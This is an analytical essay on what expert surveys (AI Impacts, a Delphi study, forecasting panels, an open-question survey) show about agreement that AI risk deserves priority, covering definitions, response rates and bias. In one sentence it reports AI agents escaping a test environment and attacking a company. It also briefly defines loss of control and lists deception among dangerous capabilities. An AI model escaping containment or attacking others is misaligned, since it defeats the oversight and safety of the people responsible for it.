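# Expert agreement that reducing AI risk should be a priority: what the surveys and statements establish

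## The claim of agreement and the terms needed to judge it

AI safety research aims to reduce the risks of artificial intelligence systems rather than to make them more capable. Since 2016, several groups have asked AI researchers whether this work should get more attention, and most of those who answer say it should. Other groups have collected researchers' signatures under public warnings. The claim that experts agree reducing AI risk should be a priority is based on these surveys and statements.

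Much of the evidence comes from AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, California, that has surveyed the field four times. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) published the results of the October 2023 survey, which 2,778 researchers answered, in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. In the abstract, they report "disagreement about whether faster or slower AI progress would be better" for humanity's future, but "broad agreement" that research to minimise the risks of AI should have a higher priority. Seven in ten respondents wanted safety research to have a higher priority. About 35% preferred AI progress to be slower than its current pace, and 38% preferred it to be faster.

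These findings do not contradict each other, but only one of them tends to be repeated. When the paper appeared in a journal in October 2025, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues kept "broad agreement" in the abstract and dropped the sentence on pace. The finding on pace is still in the body of the paper, and a short abstract cannot include everything. Although about three in ten respondents had not said that safety research should be prioritised, Pillay (2024) had written a year earlier in *Katja Grace*, a TIME profile of the survey's lead author, that researchers' views vary widely but that "they all agree" on the need to prioritise it.

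### Agreement on priority, on probability and on policy

Suppose a town council hears that an old bridge may be unsafe. One member puts the chance of a collapse this decade at one in ten, another at one in a thousand. Both can vote to move the bridge up the inspection list, because an inspection costs little and a collapse would kill people. They may then disagree about whether to close it to lorries.

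The council agrees on priority, meaning that its members think something deserves more attention or resources than it gets now, or a place among the most pressing problems. They don't agree on probability, which would mean similar estimates of how likely a stated outcome is, or on policy, which would mean support for the same action. For AI, that action might be a pause, a law that requires audits, or a specific increase in research funding. People can also agree on probability but not on priority. For example, two people who both put the chance of a disaster at 1% can still disagree about whether that risk is worth spending money on.

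Agreement on priority is the easiest kind to find in the surveys, partly because of how researchers ask about it. Grace and colleagues asked whether society should prioritise safety research more or less than it does now, on a five-point scale from "much less" to "much more". Someone who wants a modest increase and someone who wants to redirect a large part of the field can both answer on the "more" side of that scale. Respondents can also want safety research to have more priority than it has now without ranking it above other work. In the same survey, most respondents judged the alignment problem (that an advanced AI system may do exactly what people ask for but not what they want) to be important, but they did not generally think it more valuable to work on today than other problems in AI.

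Grace and colleagues asked respondents for the probability that AI causes human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human control over the future. The median answer was 5% or 10%, depending on the wording. A median is only the middle answer, so individual estimates could still be much higher or lower. Questions about "concern" do not measure probability. When the team asked how much concern eleven possible scenarios deserved, they noted that a respondent might call a scenario concerning because it seemed likely, disastrous, or both, and that the answers could not separate these reasons.

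The question about pace is the closest to a policy question. Respondents chose the rate of global AI progress over the next five years that would make them most optimistic for humanity, assuming that any change in speed would affect all projects equally. No law or treaty could guarantee that, so a researcher might prefer slower progress and still oppose every available means of slowing it.

### Whom the five kinds of source count

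To survey a defined population, the organisers draw up a list of people, then write to all of them or to a random sample. For the 2023 round, AI Impacts looked for the email address of every researcher who had published in the previous year at six leading AI venues. About 18,500 addresses worked, and 15% of those people replied. The organisers count every reply, including those from people who think safety research already gets too much attention, so dissent lowers the percentage who agree. The results leave out people who ignored the email and anyone not on the list, such as engineers who build AI systems but do not publish. If the people who reply hold different opinions from those who do not, the result has non-response bias. AI Impacts tried to limit this bias by describing the topic in the invitation as "the future of AI progress" and not mentioning risk, as Grace explains in its *FAQ*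 on the survey's methods.

The signatures on an open statement do not give a percentage of agreement, because there is no list of everyone who could have signed. There is usually no record of who declined to sign or never saw the statement. In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American organisation, published a single sentence that called reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority, and hundreds of researchers and company leaders signed it. Pollsters later asked groups of known size about the same sentence. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), a survey built around an event at Harvard University, compares two of these polls. In July 2023, 70% of 1,001 American voters agreed with the sentence, and in 2024 about 40% of 273 Harvard undergraduates did. Neither group consists of AI experts, so the polls cannot show how AI researchers at large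 would have answered. Unlike a list of signatories, they do show how much support for the same sentence can vary between populations.

A government or another institution chooses the writers of a report by appointed experts. One example is the International AI Safety Report, whose lead author is the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) cites it for a list of threats ranging from algorithmic bias to catastrophic loss of control. Only the appointed experts' views count, and readers receive them as a common text with no tally of votes. Readers can see that an appointed expert disagrees with a paragraph only if the writers mention the dispute.

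Between September and November 2025, Saeri and colleagues ran a Delphi study, a survey in several anonymous rounds, with 272 experts from 37 countries. After the first round, participants saw how others had rated each item and why, and could then revise their own ratings; 214 people completed all three rounds. Participants needed two years in a relevant role or at least three substantive contributions on AI governance and risk, and people could nominate themselves through a public form. The study therefore covers specialists in AI risk and leaves out the much larger number of AI researchers who work on something else. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that volunteers for such a study may worry more about AI than other experts do.

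They are unusually strict, however, about the word "consensus", using it only where at least 90% of the ratings lie within one point of the median on a five-point scale and more than 60% fall on the median itself. They apply it only to judgements of who is vulnerable to a risk and who is responsible for it, not to estimates of how severe the risks are. "Broad agreement" in the 2023 abstract is a looser term, and readers have to decide for themselves whether seven in ten is broad.

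A forecasting panel consists of people recruited to estimate dates or probabilities. Some panels include superforecasters, people with an accurate record in forecasting tournaments, whatever their field. A panel's forecast depends a good deal on who its members are. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, from the Forecasting Research Institute, reports forecasts collected in spring 2026 of when an AI model would succeed four times out of five at software tasks that take a human expert eight hours or more. The median superforecaster said 2028, the median expert 2030 and the median member of the public 2037. A reader who saw only one of these medians would not know how much the groups differed. Such a panel can help readers judge how probable something is, but it doesn't show what its members think society should do.

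### From misinformation to extinction

"AI risk" has no single meaning. Saeri and colleagues used a taxonomy that condenses 1,725 risks from 74 earlier frameworks into 24 categories and seven domains: discrimination and toxic content, privacy and security, misinformation, malicious use, human–computer interaction, social and environmental harm, and failures of AI systems themselves.

Some AI risks are harms that people already experience, such as deepfakes, fraud and biased decisions. Misuse means deliberately using AI to do damage, for example to write malware or develop a weapon. Other harms, such as unemployment or the concentration of wealth and power in a few firms, can occur without anyone intending harm. Loss of control means that AI systems pursue goals nobody intended and people can no longer correct or stop them. Extinction differs from most of these risks because it is an outcome,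 which either misuse or loss of control might in principle cause.

The meaning of "catastrophic" also varies between studies. Saeri and colleagues counted an outcome as catastrophic if it caused, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in financial losses. They raised the financial threshold from $10 billion after pilot tests because some of the harms already exceed $10 billion every year. They compare their results with those of an earlier forecasting tournament, which used a threshold of 800 million deaths. Two experts using these different definitions could give the same probability of "catastrophe" and still have very different views of the future.

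Because "AI risk" is such a broad term, it is easier to agree that reducing it should be a priority. One researcher may worry about deepfakes, another about engineered viruses and a third about loss of control. Each may think the other two are mistaken, yet all three can say that society should do more about AI risk. The definition of safety research that Grace and colleagues used covers all three concerns, since it includes any AI-related research whose primary aim is to minimise risks rather than improve capabilities. Its examples range from formal verification (mathematical proof that a system meets its specification) to long-term existential risk. A researcher who dismisses the risk of extinction can therefore ask for more safety research while thinking only of formal verification.

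Saeri and colleagues' results fit this account. They asked all their experts to pick the three of the 24 risks that concerned them most for the next five years. The most common choice was weapons and cyberattacks, picked by 26.8%. Random picking would have given each risk 12.5%, so the choices cluster somewhat, but no risk came near a majority. Saeri and colleagues describe the pattern as "dispersion rather than consensus", even though all the experts had chosen to work on AI risk.

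It is harder to say how much broad definitions of safety research inflate the figures. Grace and colleagues gave a random half of the respondents to the priority question one extra example of safety research, on measuring and reducing bias in AI models, and their answers did not differ measurably from those of the other half. But the original definition was already broad, so the test cannot show how a narrow one would have changed the answers. *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021), an earlier survey of machine-learning researchers, defined AI safety as making systems more robust, more trustworthy and better at following their operators' intentions, and 68% of respondents wanted it to have more priority. The paper cautions that differing definitions might explain the rise from 47% in a similar survey of 2016. They are unlikely to explain all of it, since the AI Impacts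 surveys show a comparable rise over several years with essentially the same question. The overall level of support is still uncertain, however, because no question in these surveys covered only a narrow kind of safety research.

People also disagree about whether the various concerns reinforce one another. One person quoted in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* said that "the different concerns all add together as an emphasis to be careful". In the same article, Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a communications researcher and journalist, reported unease among some in the AI community, who claim that attention to existential risk comes at the expense of other issues. A broad majority is a sound reason to do more about all the concerns if they reinforce one another, but if they compete for money and legislators' time, the majority may split once a budget has to be set.

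### Three questions for every case

To judge any survey, letter or report, a reader needs to know whom the organisers asked, exactly what those people agreed to, and what follows if they are right.

The question of whom the organisers asked covers the list of people, the share who replied, and who answered the particular item. Far fewer people may have answered an item than the headline number. AI Impacts assigned most of its questions to random subsets to keep the survey short, and 1,329 of the 2,778 respondents answered the one about priority. Because the assignment was random, the smaller number only reduces precision, but a low number on an item that people chose to skip would be a warning that the answers might not be representative.

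What the experts agreed to depends on small differences in wording. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), 77% of a sample of AI experts agreed that "technical researchers should be concerned with catastrophic risks". Someone can hold this view about professional responsibility while thinking a catastrophe very unlikely, and without supporting a larger budget. Wording also matters in forecasts, though less obviously. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* announced a long-running expert panel. According to a reader's comment under it, the panel's report was corrected after presenting 23% as the probability of a scenario of rapid AI progress by 2030. The experts had instead predicted that 23% of their fellow panellists would say, in 2030, that this scenario best matched events. An expert who is certain that progress will be slow could still give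 that answer if she expected 23% of her colleagues to misjudge it.

Even when survey results are correct, they often imply less than a headline suggests, though what they imply can still be important. Grace does not consider the surveys' forecasts reliable. She thinks people should treat them as rough estimates that justify urgent further analysis more than action on the exact numbers. She argues that they are still worth collecting because many people assumed nobody working in AI was worried about extinction, which would have been a good reason for the public to relax. In her view, the answers refute that assumption even if every individual probability is wrong.

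Saeri and colleagues asked experts how severe each risk was and who should deal with it, but not which measures would work or what they would cost. Even if the experts are right about how severe a risk is, the next dollar should not necessarily go towards reducing it, since spending that dollar on a moderate risk with a cheap remedy may do more good.

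## The AI Impacts surveys: seven in ten researchers want more safety research

Katja Grace and her colleagues at AI Impacts have asked AI researchers almost the same question about safety research four times since 2016. About 47% of those who answered in 2016 wanted society to give this research more priority than it did then. The share was 69% in 2022, 70% in 2023 and 72% in 2024. But most of the people AI Impacts contacted did not reply, and critics have argued that the surveys make the field look more worried than it is.

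### How AI Impacts ran the four rounds

The 2016 and 2022 rounds covered people who had published at NeurIPS or ICML, two leading machine-learning conferences. *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, AI Impacts' announcement of its latest results, reports that 352 people responded in 2016 and 738 in 2022. In 2022 the organisers wrote to a random half of those who had published at the two conferences the year before. In 2023 they wrote to everyone they could reach, and added three more conferences (ICLR, AAAI and IJCAI) and a journal (JMLR). A wider pool could have changed the results even if nobody had changed their mind, so Grace and colleagues compared the 2023 respondents who had published at NeurIPS or ICML with the full sample. They found very similar opinions wherever they checked.

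For the 2023 survey, the team collected about 21,800 names from publications and found email addresses for 92% of them, although 1,607 of the addresses did not work. They first tested whether payment would raise the response rate by offering 5% of the list $50, or an equal donation to charity, and another 5% nothing. The response rate was substantially higher in the group offered payment, so they extended the offer to everyone, including those initially offered nothing. They sent most invitations on 15 October, followed up with four reminders, and closed the survey on 24 October.

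Paying respondents can reduce bias as well as raise the response rate. People who worry about AI may answer a survey about its future without being paid, but those who find the subject dull or overblown need another reason to spend 15 minutes on it, and $50 may be enough.

About half of the respondents, chosen at random, got the question on safety research. They were ordinary publishing researchers, not chosen for eminence. The median respondent had spent five years in the area of AI they had worked in longest, so many were probably still early in their careers.

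AI Impacts ran the fourth round in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026. The figures for this round come from press coverage, mainly by Portfolio, a Hungarian business news site, not from the survey paper. Portfolio reports that the organisers sent invitations to 19,874 addresses of people who had published at the same six venues in 2023. They received 2,052 responses, or 10%, and analysed 1,580 after removing those from people invited by mistake. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, a Czech article mainly about interviews with laboratory employees, also puts the response rate at about a tenth. AI Impacts calls this round the largest survey of AI researchers at the time. That can't be right, because its own 2023 round had 2,778 respondents.

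The organisers think the 2024 sample probably underrepresents researchers at the companies that build the most advanced systems, because these companies publish less and less at the six venues. The answers were also more than 18 months old when they appeared. Researchers gave them before July 2026, when AI agents from OpenAI escaped from a test environment and attacked the company Hugging Face, and before September 2026, when Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, called for a slower pace of development.

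### The question about priority

Grace and colleagues asked how much priority society should give AI safety research compared with the priority it has now. Respondents chose an answer on a five-point scale.

Respondents first read a definition of AI safety research, which covered any AI-related research aimed primarily at reducing risks rather than improving capabilities. It excluded risk reduction that results only from making systems more capable. For example, work to improve a system's translations would not count, even though a better translation system makes fewer dangerous mistakes.

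Grace and colleagues listed four examples:

- work that makes machine-learning algorithms easier for people to interpret, for the sake of safety and robustness;
- research on long-term existential risks from AI;
- formal verification specific to AI;
- policy research on how to maximise the public benefits of AI.

The policy example has little to do with risk, so a respondent with no worries about AI could still support something on the list.

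This definition came from the earlier surveys. In 2023, a random half of the respondents to this question saw a version that also included the example of methods to identify, measure and reduce biases in AI models, so that decisions are fair and ethical.

Grace and colleagues checked whether the addition mattered by comparing the two groups' average answers with a Welch t-test, a standard test of whether two groups differ by more than chance would explain. The averages were 0.03 standard deviations apart, and chance alone would produce a gap at least that large more than half the time (t(1327) = −0.58, p = 0.564), so they combined the groups into one sample of 1,329. Even with a sample of that size, the test could have missed a true difference of a tenth of a standard deviation. But there is no evidence that leaving out the example kept many people from answering "more".

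| Round | Venues | Respondents to the survey | "More" or "much more" | "Much more" alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2 | 352 | about 47% | below about 17% |
| 2022 | 2 | 738 | 69% | about a third |
| 2023 | 6 | 2,778 | 70% | about a third |
| December 2024 | 6 | 1,580 | 72% | not in the press reports |

The "much more" column is less exact than the others. In a blog post on the 2023 results, AI Impacts reported that about a third of respondents chose "much more" in both 2022 and 2023, over twice the share in 2016. So nearly half of the seven in ten want what they consider a large increase, and the rest want some increase. AI Impacts did not ask either group how much money or how many researchers they had in mind.

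Almost the whole rise came between 2016 and 2022. The changes since then are too small to interpret, because two samples of this size would often differ by two percentage points even if opinion had stayed the same. Support stayed about level even though much else changed. In the fourteen months between the 2022 and 2023 rounds, OpenAI released ChatGPT and GPT-4, two open letters on AI risk attracted wide publicity, and governments began to address regulation. Respondents' combined forecast in 2022 gave an even chance that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2060. That date moved to 2047 in the 2023 survey, and Portfolio gives 2042 for the 2024 round. Over the same period, the share who wanted more safety research rose by only three points. Researchers' support for safety research apparently does not depend much on how soon they expect such machines.

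Respondents answered relative to the priority safety research had at the time, though. If it had a higher priority in 2024 than in 2022, a researcher who answered "more" both times wanted it to have a higher priority the second time than the first. Respondents may therefore want more safety research than they did in 2022, even though the share answering "more" stayed at about 70%.

*Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* reports the 2019 survey in which 68% wanted AI safety to have more priority. Baobao Zhang, who co-authored the 2016 AI Impacts paper, ran it with several colleagues. If its question is close enough to the AI Impacts question to compare, most of the rise since 2016 had happened by 2019, and publicity about chatbots cannot explain that part. The comparison is loose because the 2019 survey's definition of AI safety included making systems more robust and trustworthy,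 which almost any engineer would favour. The AI Impacts wording might have drawn less support in the same year.

### Researchers do not agree about pace

The same respondents were divided on how fast AI should advance. Asked in 2023 which pace over the next five years would make them most optimistic for humanity's future, 4.8% chose "much slower", 29.9% "somewhat slower", 26.9% the current speed, 22.8% "somewhat faster" and 15.6% "much faster". Slightly more respondents wanted faster progress than slower, but most on both sides wanted only a modest change. Almost 80% of all respondents chose the current speed or one step either side of it.

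Portfolio reports that in December 2024, 34% wanted faster progress, 34% slower and 29% the current speed. These figures add up to 97%, and Portfolio does not explain the missing 3%, which is too large to be due to rounding. Support for "much slower" rose from 5% to 9%, but the total for slower progress did not rise, so the share who chose "somewhat slower" must have fallen to about 25%. Since 2023, therefore, support for faster progress had fallen slightly, and some of those who already wanted slower progress had come to want it much slower.

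Many researchers want more safety research without wanting AI to slow down. In 2024, 72% wanted more safety research, and 63% chose the current pace of AI progress or a faster one. Even if these groups overlapped as little as possible, 35% of respondents would hold both views. The figures for 2023 give the same minimum. A politician who cites the 72% in support of a pause is therefore attributing to many of these researchers a view they did not express.

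The difference may arise partly because respondents can favor more safety research without weighing a tradeoff, since the question does not mention what society would have to give up. When asked about pace, a researcher who wants the benefits of AI sooner has to weigh them against the risks, because a slower pace delays both.

There is little more recent evidence on pace. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* describes an online poll of 103 researchers that the publication Cybernews ran between 1 and 9 October 2026. Almost 40% wanted to slow the development of the most advanced AI systems. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026), which appears to cover the same poll, reports that more than half favoured slowing or stopping it. Even if the sample were random, the margin of error would be almost ten percentage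 points either way. Cybernews also asked about the most advanced systems, while AI Impacts asked about AI progress in general. The poll is compatible with a move towards caution since 2024, but it's too small and too different from the AI Impacts surveys to establish one.

### What the people who did not reply could change

The margin of error for 70% of 1,329 people is about 2.5 percentage points, or 1.96 × √(0.7 × 0.3 ÷ 1,329). It measures how much the result might have changed if different people had been randomly chosen to answer the question. It would be a good measure of the uncertainty if nearly everyone AI Impacts contacted had replied, but 85% did not, and the margin doesn't account for them.

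The response rate limits how much the non-respondents could change this result. Of every 100 researchers invited in 2023, 15 replied. If 70% of those 15 want more safety research, that is 10.5% of everyone invited. The true share among those invited would be 10.5% if all 85 non-respondents disagreed and 95.5% if they all agreed, and the replies alone cannot rule out any figure in between. For a majority of the whole group to want more safety research, about 46.5% of the non-respondents would have to agree.

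The 2024 round is less conclusive. The response rate was 10%, and 72% of respondents were in favour, so the share of all invited researchers in favour could be anywhere from 7.2% to 97.2%. For a majority to be in favour, about 47.6% of the non-respondents would have to agree. If the organisers' mistaken invitations all went to people who replied, the effective response rate was nearer 8% and the range is slightly wider.

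Neither extreme is believable, since the 85% who did not respond would not all have given the same answer to a question that split respondents 70 to 30. Even if support among non-respondents in 2023 was 23 percentage points lower than among respondents, most of the researchers AI Impacts contacted would still have wanted more safety research. The claim that a majority want it therefore holds even with a good deal of bias, but any difference between the two groups would change the seven-in-ten figure.

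Much of the argument over the likelihood of a gap of more than 23 points concerned a different result, the share of respondents who gave at least a 10% chance to extinction or a similarly bad outcome. In a discussion under *Survey of 2,778 AI authors*, a post about the 2023 results, one reader worried that people who feared AI had been more willing to answer. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, calculated that if researchers concerned about risk were three times as likely to reply as the others, the true share would be about 20% instead of the roughly 40% reported. He found a threefold difference implausibly large.

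His method works for the priority question too. If only half of the researchers AI Impacts contacted in 2023 wanted more safety research, that half would have had to be 2.3 times as likely to reply as the other half for the survey to show 70%, with response rates of 21% and 9%. Under Christiano's threefold difference, the true share would be 44%, a large minority but not a majority.

The differences that Grace and colleagues could measure are smaller than that. In 2023, women responded at about 66% of the average rate, and people who had done their undergraduate degree in Asia at 84%. But these differences are demographic, and a person's opinion of a subject is a more obvious reason to answer a survey about it than where they studied. The fall in the response rate, from 15% in 2023 to 10% in 2024, is slightly more relevant. If supporters of safety research were much keener to reply than everyone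 else, one would expect their share of the sample to grow as other people lost interest. The share in favour rose by only two points. That is some evidence against a large bias, but it is weak because the organisers changed the list of people from one year to the next.

### The dispute over bias

Scientific American's 2024 article on the survey reported criticisms that the questions were leading, that AI Impacts' funding made its results suspect, and that too few people had replied. Grace answered these and other objections in the October 2025 AI Impacts FAQ. In most of her answers, she defends the survey's best-known result, that the median researcher gives extinction or disempowerment at least a 5% chance. Only some of those answers also support the result on safety research.

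She answers that a 15% response rate is normal. An analysis of 199 surveys found a median response rate of 26%, but the expected rate for surveys with more than 20,000 invitations was only about 10%. A more recent survey of AI researchers, by O'Donovan and colleagues, had a response rate of 4%. These comparisons are a good defence of the organisers' competence, but they do not address bias, since a survey with a normal response rate can still have a skewed sample.

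The invitation is a stronger answer to that worry, because it did not mention risk. People who don't know that a survey is about risk can't decide whether to take part on that basis, so this answer also applies to the priority question. But Grace accepts that some recipients recognise the organisers, and that people who work on AI safety are probably keener to take part. A handful wrote in to check that their colleagues had received an invitation. On the other hand, the team tried different logos and affiliations and got similar response rates.

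Grace also reports that about 15% of the people who opened the survey left without answering anything. Of those who answered at least one question, 95% reached the end, and even the most-skipped ordinary question got an answer from 90% of those who saw it. Grace uses these numbers to defend the risk estimates, but they can also be used to test the priority result. If 100 people opened the survey and the priority question was skipped as often as any ordinary question, about 73 would have answered it, and 70% of them is 51. So even if everyone else opposed more safety research, just over half of those who opened the survey wanted it. Drop-outs among people who opened the survey therefore cannot explain the majority, although the absence of people who never opened it might.

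Overrepresentation of the AI safety community cannot explain this majority either. Grace uses a question about how much thought respondents had given to the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. Only 10.3% said the topic had been a particular interest, which she takes as a rough upper limit on the share who belonged to that community. Even if all of them wanted more safety research, removing them from the sample would lower the share in favour only from 70% to about 67%.

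Some researchers may also have refused to take part because they dislike the survey or its organisers. Grace knows of a few such cases, and a tiny informal poll suggested that they might make up around 10% of non-respondents, though she thinks this unlikely. If that figure were right, all of them opposed more safety research, and the other non-respondents thought like the respondents, then 64% of everyone AI Impacts contacted would want more safety research.

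Some of Grace's other replies concern only risk. She finds that the women who responded expected less extreme outcomes, good or bad, than the men did. People with an undergraduate degree from Asia were less likely to respond, and those who did gave higher median estimates of the risk of extinction or disempowerment, so she concludes that an unbiased sample would have produced higher estimates. That may be right, but people in such a sample would not necessarily want more safety research. Someone who thinks the danger is great might also think that research can do little about it.

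Her strongest argument on risk is that respondents who had hardly thought about the subject, having discussed smarter-than-human machines a few times at most, gave a median risk estimate of 5%, the same as the whole sample. Such people are unlikely to have answered the survey out of fear of AI. The argument is convincing for the median risk, but it isn't direct evidence about priority, because a researcher can put the risk at 5% and be content with the present amount of safety research. The equivalent evidence about priority would be the share of this group who answered "more" or "much more".

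The charge that the questions are leading is harder to dismiss for priority than for risk. Grace replies that the team had test respondents think aloud as they answered, and that it asks about important topics in several ways to see whether the wording matters. Three wordings of the extinction question gave medians of 5% or 10%, but the two versions of the priority question differed by only one example. Both used the appealing word "safety" and neither mentioned a trade-off. This may not push people towards alarm, but it does make "more" an easy answer. The question about the alignment problem asked respondents to compare it with other problems in AI, and they did not generally favour work on alignment.

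Grace says that money for this kind of work has been easy to find, so her team has little reason to please anyone. Much of the money goes to the respondents. She thinks it would be strange to spend about $100,000 on reducing bias and then introduce bias to please the funders. Readers who distrust the organisers will not find this argument about motives decisive. The team's openness is a better safeguard, and it protects both results equally. The team registered its analysis in advance and published the full set of questions, and AI Impacts offers a reanalysis of the 2023 data with open-source code. A sceptic can check whether 70% is the correct figure for the people who replied.

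Learning what non-respondents think would require persuading more of them to answer. The reader who worried about bias in 2024 suggested writing to a random sample of about 4,000 researchers and paying each respondent more, perhaps $100. If a quarter of them replied, this would cost about as much as AI Impacts says it spent on payments in 2023, and the margin of error on a question that every respondent answered would still be under three points. If 40% replied and 70% of those were in favour, the share of non-respondents who would also have to be in favour for a majority would fall from 46.5% to about 37%. With the same 70% support, more than 71% of the sample would have to reply to prove a majority without any assumption about non-respondents.

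## Surveys that asked which risks and which measures come first

In the summer of 2024, a team at University College London asked AI researchers, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" About 3% of the answers concerned extinction or a similar catastrophe. Five months later, 72% of respondents to the AI Impacts survey wanted society to give safety research more priority. These results can both be right, so we can infer little from researchers' support for safety research about which risk they would put first.

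### What researchers name without a prompt

For *What are AI researchers worried about?* (2026), O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues listed 165,226 people who had posted AI papers to an online repository since 2020. They emailed a random selection of 99,516 and offered no payment. The paper reports a response rate of 7.6%, which counts all 7,595 surveys that recipients started. The analysis uses only the 4,260 surveys that were completed, by about 4% of the people invited.

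Of these respondents, 3,718 wrote an answer to the open question. The team sorted the answers by hand, placing each in up to three categories, so the percentages add up to more than 100. The table gives the eight most common answers and three others.

| Greatest worry | Share of answers |
|---|---|
| Malicious use, by criminals or others who intend harm | 10.6% |
| Misuse, meaning incorrect or inappropriate use | 9.9% |
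| Misinformation | 8.8% |
| Effects on jobs | 7.1% |
| Poor public understanding of AI | 5.4% |
| General effects on society | 5.2% |
| Hype | 5.1% |
| Bias | 4.5% |
| Alignment and control | 4.0% |
| Existential risk | 3.4% |
| Nothing | 1.4% |

The 3.4% for existential risk, about 126 people, depends partly on how the answers were sorted. A worry that AI might not share human values was counted under "alignment and control", and there were separate categories for advanced AI (2.0%), unspecified fears about safety (1.6%) and loss of human agency (1.0%). The five categories add up to 12%, which is a maximum because the same answer could appear in more than one. Some of the people who wrote about malicious use may also have been thinking of mass deaths, though one said they were not worried about a rogue superintelligence. Even if those answers are included, most researchers named something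 else.

The low response rate is unlikely to change that. AI Impacts, which runs the rival survey, objects that O'Donovan and colleagues did not report any effort to reduce or measure non-response bias. The criticism is fair, but even if researchers who would have named existential risk were only a third as likely to reply as everyone else, their true share would still be just under 10%.

The open question recorded only each person's greatest worry, so more than the 3.4% who named extinction may have been concerned about it. The same respondents also chose from a list of possible harms, and Tech Brew (2025) reports that 77% selected misinformation and 65% the use of personal data without consent. Only 8.8% had named misinformation as their greatest worry, and 4.0% privacy. Karanam, one of the paper's co-authors, answers the title question of a public article, *Are AI researchers concerned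 about the existential threat of AI?*, with "Our survey suggests not". The open question can't support that answer, because the same reasoning would imply that researchers were not concerned about privacy, when most of them were.

Answers to open-ended questions also depend on what respondents have heard about. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* found that more than three-quarters of experts agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, but only 21% had heard of "instrumental convergence", the prediction that advanced AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue the same sub-goals, such as keeping themselves running. A researcher who has never come across this argument is unlikely to name it as her greatest worry, but she may agree with it after hearing it explained. Misinformation needs no explanation, and respondents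 raise it repeatedly. *Do as I Say, Not as You Do* (2026), a survey of practitioners and the public, finds inaccurate information among the most pressing concerns, as the Pew Research Center did in 2025.

### Why few can name extinction while most want more safety research

A researcher who builds software that reads medical scans might worry most that it will fail without warning on patients unlike those in its training data. O'Donovan and colleagues would count her answer under "performance", along with 4.0% of the answers. If AI Impacts then asked her whether safety research should have more priority, she would probably answer "more", because the survey's definition of safety research includes work on interpretability and robustness. She would give both answers without changing her mind or considering extinction.

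The 3% could also leave out people who take extinction seriously. A researcher may give extinction a 5% chance and still write "jobs" because he is nearly certain of mass unemployment within a few years.

O'Donovan and colleagues used an open question to ask researchers which worry came to mind first, while AI Impacts asked whether safety research should get more or less priority. Only 1.4% of researchers told O'Donovan and colleagues that they had no worries, so the two results don't conflict. Researchers can also want more safety research without being pessimistic about AI. In the same survey, 87% thought that AI's benefits outweighed its risks or balanced them, and only 9% thought the risks were greater. O'Donovan and colleagues also cite a survey of 2,352 AI scientists by Bao and colleagues, in which the largest group, 41%, saw both high risks and high benefits, which gives them reason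 to want the technology and to want it safer.

The open answers undermine the stronger claim that the field's support for safety research is mainly support for preventing extinction. Anyone who cites the 72% to direct money to that one problem needs a further argument. But O'Donovan and colleagues go too far in the other direction when they conclude that policymakers should work on risks of clear public concern "rather than speculating on future potential risks". How often people name a risk as their greatest worry is a poor guide to how much it matters. Environmental damage was the greatest worry in only 1.3% of the answers, and few people would see that as a reason to ignore it.

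### Eighteen possible catastrophes and no leading concern

Saeri and colleagues gave their experts a fixed list of 24 risks instead of asking them to name risks in a blank text box. They invited 826 people to their Delphi study, drawn from a database they had compiled and from other participants' recommendations, and 163 (20%) completed the survey. The other 109 or so of the 272 panellists came through professional networks or the public self-nomination form. About 45% of those who gave an employer worked at universities, and only nine people worked at a company developing the most advanced AI.

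The panellists rated the risks in September 2025 and could revise their ratings in October and November. In the later rounds the team pre-filled each person's previous ratings, so anyone who did nothing kept them.

To rate a risk, a panellist divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, for the period to 2030. Most of the results are for a "business as usual" scenario, with no additional measures against AI risks. On average, the panellists gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of catastrophic harm. The average chance was highest for dangerous capabilities, such as deception or weapons design (21.5%), followed by weapons and cyberattacks (21.0%) and the centralisation of power (18.0%). With pragmatic, cost-effective measures in place, it stayed above 10% for five risks.

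These numbers are less alarming than they sound, because a financial loss of $100 billion was enough to count as a catastrophe. That is less than 0.1% of the world's annual output, which exceeds $100 trillion. The severity table nevertheless describes this level of financial harm as "economic collapse". Panellists who relied on that description would have given a much lower probability than those who relied on the dollar figure.

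One participant wrote that it would be extremely difficult to keep losses from biased AI under $20 billion a year, which comes to $100 billion over five years. The table has no instruction on whether to add up losses from different years, but a panellist who did so could count biased hiring and lending software as a catastrophe equivalent to a million deaths. It also had no level for losses between $10 billion and $100 billion, so a panellist who expected a loss of $50 billion had to round up or down. In the earlier forecasting tournament, where a catastrophe meant 800 million deaths, the probabilities for 2030 were between 0.01% and 0.35%. Differences in the people asked probably explain some of the gap between the two studies, but the different definitions of catastrophe must explain a lot of it.

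The figures are also averages, which a few very high answers can raise. If nine panellists in ten gave a risk a 2% chance of catastrophe and the tenth gave it 90%, the average would be 10.8%, and the risk would be among the 18. Saeri and colleagues report that their experts diverged sharply on how likely catastrophic outcomes were, so it would be wrong to say that the experts agree on a 10% chance.

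Panellists rated the severity only of risks on which they claimed expertise. The number of raters ranged from 163 for lack of transparency to 34 for environmental harm. Environmental harm is one of the five risks that stayed above 10% even with extra measures, but that finding comes from those 34 raters, who may have chosen the field because it worried them.

Every panellist could pick top concerns from the full list, and the choices were scattered. Weapons and cyberattacks led at 26.8%, followed by the centralisation of power (23.5%), disinformation and influence campaigns (22.1%), the loss of a shared sense of reality (21.6%) and dangerous capabilities (21.6%). This spread is compatible with the severity ratings, because a panellist could give a dozen risks a 10% chance of catastrophe but choose only three as top concerns.

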